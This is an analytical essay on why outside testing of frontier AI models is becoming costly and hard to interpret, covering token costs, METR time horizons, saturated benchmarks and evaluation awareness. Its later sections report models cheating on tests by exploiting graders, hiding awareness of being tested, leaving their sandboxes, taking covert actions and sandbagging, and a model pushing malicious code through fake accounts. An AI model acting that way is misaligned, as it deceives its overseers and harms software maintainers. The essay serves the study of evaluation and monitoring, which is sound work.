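Evaluation costs more when someone tests many models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks. Its 21,730 attempts cost less than $2 each on average, but some tests cost far more than others. One pass through GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, could cost $2,829 with a frontier model.

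The $40,000 covered one run of each benchmark. Agents' results vary between runs, so a single run can be misleading. On τ-bench, a success rate of 60% on one run can fall to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs. Running every benchmark eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill to about $320,000.

Evaluators could save money on older tests by asking fewer questions. Researchers cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Others reduced the computing for a large suite of tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. This works because a small share of the questions accounts for most of the differences between models.

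Agent tests shrink by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 when evaluators keep just the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved. Each remaining task is still a long run whose result depends partly on luck, so the evaluator has to complete the whole run and usually repeat it. The method also suits safety testing poorly because it discards the tasks that almost no model has solved, which is where a dangerous new ability would first appear.

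Another way to save money is to stop repeating a test once the answer is clear. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a free tool that does this, and it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the conclusions. But those savings come from public benchmarks of questions and writing tasks. *Knowing When to Stop*, the accompanying paper, describes a typical test as 200 items with ten repeats each. An evaluator who can afford only five attempts has fewer to cut. The tool also requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, which reduces the savings on rare dangerous abilities.

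Shorter runs can also provide some of the information that longer ones do. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. However, new models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict from limited data. A short evaluation might therefore show that a new model is better than the last one without showing which new tasks it can solve.

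### Why more machines don't shorten the longest runs

An evaluator with enough machines can run 500 attempts at once, but the steps within each attempt have to happen in order because the agent can't choose its next command until it has seen the result of the previous one.

In an attempt that uses a billion tokens, most of the tokens are text the model reads, largely its own earlier work, which it can process quickly. If it writes only a tenth of the total, or 100 million tokens, at 100 tokens a second, the writing alone takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. An evaluator with a hundred machines could run a hundred attempts at once, but each would still take about 12 days.

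The runs on Zero Energy suggest that this is about right. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and used about 4.7 million tokens an hour. At that pace, a billion tokens would take about nine days. The earlier GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. A run of that length would have taken more than half of the three working days that UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, even if it ran day and night.

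Evaluators could avoid the problem if many short attempts were as good as one long one. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by splitting the same budget across ten attempts. The average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by less than three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally benefited less, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. As models improve, evaluators will probably need more long runs, which extra machines can't speed up.

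An evaluator could split a long task into stages and start separate runs partway through. The Last Ones already has 32 steps, so one run could begin at step 10 and another at step 20. These runs would show whether the model can do each stage, but not whether it can complete all of them without help, which may matter more.

### Do falling prices solve the problem?

The price of any given ability is dropping fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark results with price records from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier) gave a much wider range of 9 to 900.

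Outside evaluators don't get the full benefit, because their job is to test the newest models. They can test for last year's abilities for much less than before, but they still have to pay frontier prices to find new ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period, as models got bigger and did more reasoning. The cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or went up.

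Falling prices also make expensive evaluations more worthwhile, because an attack that takes a large budget today may soon be within reach of people with much less money. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported UK AISI's finding that open-weight models matched the hacking results of closed frontier models four to seven months later and were much cheaper to run. An expensive evaluation can therefore give defenders a few months' warning.

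The best evidence that token prices aren't the main obstacle comes from Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest test of this kind. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so the price was falling quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which would cost about $2,000 in total at the median price. UK AISI had spent five months building the network, so staff time almost certainly cost far more than the tokens.

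Sharing results would lower costs further. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that labs, academics and auditors often pay for the same tests, then publish only a final score that others can't build on. It recommends a common format for sharing the full records. This should help with models that are already public. Before a release, though, the only results to share are often the lab's own, which an outside evaluator is there partly to check.

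Labs can also give evaluators free tokens, as they do for METR. Free tokens cover most of the cost but leave evaluators dependent on the lab's goodwill. They also don't raise the limit on requests or speed up a slow endpoint, so evaluators may still have to wait.

### When money is the obstacle, and when it isn't

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run into technical problems. This is convincing for a university group that wants to compare six or nine models with proper repeats, but less so for UK AISI, at least for token costs, because its published costs per run are low. Money could still become a problem for an institute if token requirements keep growing severalfold each year and frontier prices don't fall.

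For an evaluator testing one model before release, the rate limit can matter more than the price. The 25-billion-token evaluation takes 42 hours at 10 million tokens a minute, or a week if four groups running evaluations of that size share the limit. At 1 million tokens a minute, one group would need more than 17 days. The lab can fix this by setting aside more computing for evaluators, but this leaves less for its customers and its own research.

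A higher rate limit does not shorten a single run that takes nine or twelve days. For outside evaluators to finish earlier, the lab would have to serve the model faster or give them a version of it sooner. The lab's own staff can start such a run on a checkpoint during training, but outside evaluators can do so only if the lab lets them.

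## Can outside tests still measure the strongest models?

Outside evaluators can usually still tell that a new model is better than the last one, but often not by how much. The strongest models now solve most of the tasks in several leading tests, and a test that a model nearly always passes can't show how much more the model can do. The clearest example is METR's time horizon, which historically had a margin of error of about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026). By May 2026, METR was warning that its figures for the best models were unreliable.

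### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

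METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of their successful completion times as the task's length. The model makes six attempts at every task. Software grades the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks, longer than many evaluation windows.

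METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. It can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows why the method needs tasks that models fail. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR's first estimate of its time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a slope, b, of about 0.58, which puts the 20% success rate at about 52 hours. METR would therefore need tasks that take a person more than a working week to find ones this model fails four times out of five. If a model solved every task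 in the suite, a horizon of 1,000 hours would fit the results about as well as one of 100.

The curve also hides a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When a suite has only a few long tasks, the estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks were included.

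### How the strongest models outgrew the suite

In early 2026 METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This helped at first, and the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human completion times, and METR used estimates for the rest.

The new tasks also changed the results for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to about 3.6 hours, while an early GPT-4's fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks.

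The next estimate, for Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. Lee (2026) quoted METR's David Rein in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

A noisy result can still be informative. In January, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted a frontier horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take the 12 hours literally but concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

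METR could only estimate that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. Just five of the 228 test tasks were that long, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
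| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

Mythos Preview's interval is narrower than Opus 4.6's, but it's less useful than it looks because METR didn't trust the suite in that range.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the models, updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire, and a setup guide for its agent software. METR still couldn't produce a robust measurement, because the result depended on how it scored the model's cheating.

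METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. METR tried three ways of scoring such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
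| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

All three have problems. The usual rule treats the model as unable to do a task it might have managed honestly. It puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it never did. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time human work.

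More access would not have settled which figure was right. Reading a model's reasoning can help an evaluator see that the model cheated, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done without cheating. To measure that, METR needed either tasks with no loopholes or instructions that the model would follow. METR suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat. OpenAI also acknowledged cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its system card for GPT-5.6, according to R&D World.

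METR concluded from the long-term trend and OpenAI's benchmark scores that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may well have been correct, but it would have been a weak safeguard against a model that jumped ahead of the trend, which is one of the main things an outside test should catch.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its response to these problems, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. They added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

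Models kept improving exponentially on tasks that software can check but did much worse on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

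The models have improved on these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

A growing share of the tasks that the best models still fail are slow and expensive to grade. Software can mark a thousand coding attempts overnight, but an expert has to read a proposed evaluation, and two experts may disagree about whether it's any good. METR can keep using experts to test judgement, but with fewer attempts and vaguer scores than it had for coding.

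The update also includes robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon. A month earlier, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) had recommended reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. Fithian refitted the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Elsewhere the assumption held up fairly well. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

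In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human task times, which METR treats as exact. Including their uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless the people timed on the harder tasks were also more skilled, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data from METR.

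Witkin makes a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or threaten society, because its human testers are a small, biased sample and its tasks are unlike real work. Software grades every task, no other agents interfere, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR acknowledges these differences. They are a good reason not to equate a 16-hour horizon with two days of an employee's work, but they matter less for comparing one model with the next.

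### Why harder tests are slow and expensive to build

The obvious remedy is to write harder tasks, but evaluators would also have to measure how long people take to complete them. If METR wanted three successful human times for each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours, it would need 3,600 hours of skilled work, or $540,000 at $150 an hour. METR's method uses only successful attempts, so it would also have to pay for the time of people who gave up after a week, even though it couldn't use their results.

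Spending more money doesn't remove the delay either. Several people can attempt a task at once, but timing a month-long task takes at least a month of full-time work. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each releasing a model about every 38 days, so a newer model would probably be out before the task was ready.

Evaluators also have to keep their tasks secret, because a model that has seen the answers in training will look more capable than it is. METR runs its private tasks on open-weight models only through providers that store none of the data. But this secrecy makes the tasks harder for outsiders to check.

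For hacking tests, an evaluator also needs unpublished flaws in real software to be sure that a model has never seen the answer. These flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, or four to eight times the price of the most expensive 25-billion-token evaluation described earlier. A flaw loses its value for testing once someone publishes it, because later models can learn about it in training.

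Some tests are nearly too easy for the strongest models by the time they're released. When METR released its 228-task suite, it said relatively few of the tasks were beyond the latest models. By March 2026, Cotra was describing the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve almost all of it.

### Tests that still separate the best models

UK AISI's hacking tests have kept up better, mainly because AISI has replaced them as models improved. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. About a year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI.

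The institute also tested models on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. An early version of Mythos Preview completed one of them, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. A newer version completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 matched the early Mythos on The Last Ones, and neither completed Cooling Tower. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could later nearly complete the full Last Ones simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

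Zero Energy was much harder because its defences were hardened and UK AISI had planted no way in. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the network in every completed run. Both newer models did original security research along the way. The test conditions helped them somewhat, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

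Zero Energy went from impossible for one generation of models to fully solved by the next, so success rates on it can't show whether later models are even better. UK AISI can still compare how quickly and cheaply models break in, as it did with the two Astra models. If a harder network takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, OpenAI could release about four more models in the meantime at its mid-2026 pace.

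Evaluators can still use a test that a model solves to show that the model is dangerous. When a model breaks into a hardened network every time, they can conclude that it is dangerous, and UK AISI said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' hacking abilities. Showing that a model is *not* dangerous is harder, because evaluators need a test that it fails for lack of ability. Losing hard tests therefore limits their ability to rule out danger more than their ability to detect it.

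The strongest models still score well below the maximum on some private tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one of these, FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any of the Elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved similar shares of the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges (14%, 15% and 17%), which suggests that the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how hard the challenges are for AI.

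METR has also tried a test without a pass mark. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model fastest, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each additional 1% speedup. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress.

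METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which humans and AI get equal results, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. A better model can always get a better score, at least until the speedrun approaches some physical limit. But the speedrun is only one task, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

### Does a stricter success rate solve the problem?

When Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's chart, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the chart could no longer measure models this capable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called this a red herring, because the test suite still had plenty of room to measure stronger models if METR required 80% success, and even more at 95%.

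Marcus was right that the tests still have room to measure models at an 80% success rate. Mythos Preview's horizon at that rate was about four hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, well below the 16-hour limit. But two doublings would bring it to that limit. METR finds very similar trends at the 50% and 80% success rates, and its estimates of the recent doubling time range from 89 to 131 days. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach 16 hours about six to nine months after Mythos Preview, in late 2026 or early 2027.

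Time horizons at success rates much higher than 80% are harder to measure. METR says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and time. Broken tasks would also matter far more. If one task in 50 had a faulty grader, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

The two rates also suit different purposes. An employer handing work to an AI agent cares about reliability, and 50% is a low standard for that. Someone assessing a dangerous ability has to worry about a model that succeeds half the time or less, because an attacker can try again.

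### Do the labs measure any better?

The labs' own tests also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark that OpenAI used. OpenAI rebuilt it with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and the score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones in training.

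Labs have a large supply of real work to test models on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. None of these rates is close to 100%, and OpenAI gets new tasks every day without having to invent them.

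The figures are also far below what one might expect from METR's horizons. Naam calculated that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. One reason for the gap is that METR's human testers are new to each task, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. That can't explain the whole gap, because Naam's estimates from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times the labs' figures. Real tasks are also messier, and some may have no solution.

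Internal data gives labs an advantage here, since an outside evaluator can't recreate thousands of tasks from inside OpenAI. But that data can be hard to interpret, even for the lab. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential evidence from Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it.

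## Can evaluators trust results when models recognise tests?

Evaluators can still learn a lot from a bad result, but a good one has become hard to interpret. Many frontier models now show evaluation awareness: they recognise that they may be in a test, and some behave differently when they do. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't tell how much of its good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

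A test can provide much weaker evidence of safety when models recognise it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a new model is harmful, meaning it would sabotage its developer's work. A harmless model always passes the test, and a harmful one that doesn't recognise the test fails 90% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is harmful from 10% to about 1%. Now suppose a harmful model would recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever it did. It would pass 82% of the time, so a pass would lower the chance only to about 8%.

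In this example, a failed test is still equally strong evidence of harm, because only a harmful model ever fails. Redwood Research similarly argues that good alignment results are weak evidence of alignment if the model could evade detection. In theory, evaluators could measure the abilities a model would need to evade detection, such as noticing a test or controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and then decide how far to trust the results.

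### How often models recognise tests

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news report on the paper, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. However, a model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and the 96% would be weaker evidence that Mythos 5.2 recognises tests if it also wondered about them during ordinary work.

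Rates of test recognition used to be much lower. Hobbhahn (2025) reported rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. During tests, models also searched for files with names like "grader.py".

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Both voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that, in more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox (the isolated environment it was supposed to stay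 in) only 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Some of that drop is probably real improvement, but the figures alone aren't enough to tell how much.

Models don't always disclose that they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% is hard to judge without knowing how often the model would mistake real work for a test, but the fall in disclosure is a problem for anyone who relies on what the model writes to tell whether it has recognised a test.

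Researchers can also look for awareness in a model's activations. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains with a toy model of three neurons. To build one for evaluation awareness, a researcher can record the activations on prompts that look like tests and on similar prompts that look like real use, then subtract the averages:

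d = average activations in tests − average activations in real use

The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The probe's score for a new text is a · d, where a stands for the model's activations on that text. A high score suggests that the model is treating the text as a test, but it can also mean that the probe is detecting something else the test prompts shared, such as a stilted style.

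Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that turns activations into text. It found unstated awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, and stated awareness at 0.8%. If the two groups don't overlap, an evaluator reading only the chain of thought would have found about one case in nine. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites these figures and a later result from Natural Language Autoencoders, another Anthropic tool that describes activations in words. Those descriptions showed signs of awareness 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it.

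By November 2026 Anthropic was also scoring whether awareness affected what a model did. An investigator reviewed each transcript with interpretability tools, which help work out what happens inside a model, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticised Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This criticism is fair, because nobody can adjust the safety results for awareness without knowing its effect.

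### The o3 experiment

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how recognising a test affected the behaviour of o3, an older OpenAI model. They edited the model's reasoning and recorded how often it took covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information relevant to its task. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers applied the two edits to different sets of runs.

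When its reasoning was left unedited, o3 showed only a little over half as much covert behaviour as it did when its suspicion of being tested was removed. The editing may have disturbed the model, but that can't easily explain why opposite edits had opposite effects. The ordinary test was still useful, since o3 acted covertly in 18.6% of cases even with the suspicion written into its reasoning.

An evaluator with black-box access can't run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through and having the model continue from the edited text. The evaluator could instead write "this is not a test" in the prompt, but that might make the model more suspicious.

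Making a model suspect that it is being tested is easier. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a prompt, telling Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. In an environment built to tempt models into cheating, this lowered the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

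That experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it fits with peralice's other observation that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a whole benchmark of such environments, yet seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much. Someone who saw only the benchmark score would have thought Fable 5.2 far more honest.

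This method shows that a model is sensitive to tests, but not how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If a model already suspects a test almost every time, the evaluator most needs to know how it behaves when it doesn't.

### When awareness makes a model look worse

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how a test works and what it rewards, which is called "metagaming". To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing them. Outside evaluators would struggle to repeat this study because they don't have OpenAI's records of real use.

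A model may behave worse in a test if it thinks nobody can get hurt. In July 2026, during UK AISI's hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

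The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides its victims aren't real is dangerous whatever its motives. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. It also reported that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

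### Can outsiders build tests that models don't recognise?

Realistic tests are the main remedy that doesn't require deeper access. UK AISI built a tool to simulate real-world use of a model, building on Petri, an open-source program for alignment evaluations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably tell the tool's transcripts from real ones. The scenarios varied the research purpose, the type of activity, the model's degree of autonomy, and whether it faced replacement.

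That was a success for an outside evaluator, but when UK AISI later found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, it still could not rule out that awareness of being tested had affected their behaviour. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Evaluators therefore have to keep rebuilding their tests, even those that are still hard enough.

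Labs also have better material for realistic tests. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. For agent tasks, another model simulates the software tools' responses, using a snapshot of the original code and the recorded tool calls. Anthropic has based scenarios on real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. An outside evaluator usually has to invent such material or ask the lab for it.

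Even the labs don't think they have solved the problem. OpenAI says inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal to a model that it is being tested. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among the limitations of its safety case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Which kinds of access would help?

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have several kinds of access beyond the usual prompts and outputs. Each helps with a different question:

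| Access | Question |
|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Does the model mention a test, and does it deceive on purpose or by accident? |
| Editable reasoning | Does the model behave differently if it stops mentioning the test? |
| Fine-tuning | Does a low score reflect a lack of ability, or is the model holding back? |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Has safety training removed a harmful tendency or only suppressed it? |
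| Activations | Does the model recognise the test without writing so? |
| Steering | How does the model behave when researchers weaken its internal sense of being in a test? |

The raw chain of thought is the easiest of these to use, because anyone can read it, but it may be getting less informative. 凤凰网科技's article reports that when UK AISI had GPT-6 Astra answer mathematics problems without writing out its working, the model solved ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

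*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. An evaluator who gets the full chain of thought in 2027 may therefore learn less from it than they would have in 2025.

Fine-tuning matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's risk report considers whether a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, to improve its chances of deployment or reduce monitoring. If a little training on similar tasks sharply raises the score, the model probably had more ability than it first showed. An evaluator who can only rewrite the prompt can't check this as well.

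Steering uses the direction d from the probe. While the model runs, researchers subtract some multiple of d from its activations:

new activations = a − k × d

A larger k weakens the model's representation of a test more. Anthropic tried a version of this steering on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Unlike editing a model's reasoning, steering can affect awareness that the model never writes down. But pushing the activations far enough in almost any direction can make a model behave oddly, so an evaluator would need to compare the results with those from a random push of the same size.

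### Apollo's proposal for equal access

Apollo proposes that if a lab's own evaluators relied on a kind of access, outside evaluators should get functionally equivalent access. The lab could refuse only if it showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked just as well. For example, a lab that used steering to make its model less aware of tests would have to offer outside evaluators an endpoint that let them do the same.

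A lab would find it hard to dismiss this rule as impractical, because it has already built the tools and decided they were worth using. The rule would also let outsiders check experiments like Anthropic's instead of reading about them. But a lab that does little white-box work would owe outsiders very little, and might have a reason to keep doing little. Apollo therefore also asks for a minimum standard that covers activations, fine-tuning, the raw chain of thought and versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo is a company that evaluates models, so it has an interest in deeper access, but the o3 result supports its case.

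### Do outsiders have the tools to use deeper access?

Activations are not much use to someone who can't interpret them. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer would produce a million numbers for every token, or 50 billion for a transcript of 50,000 tokens.

Labs are better placed than outside evaluators to interpret these numbers. The Mythos Preview system card describes Anthropic monitoring internal activations across reinforcement learning transcripts on a large scale, which requires access to the activations and a lot of computing power. Anthropic also builds monitors for its own production systems using tools that translate internal activity into text.

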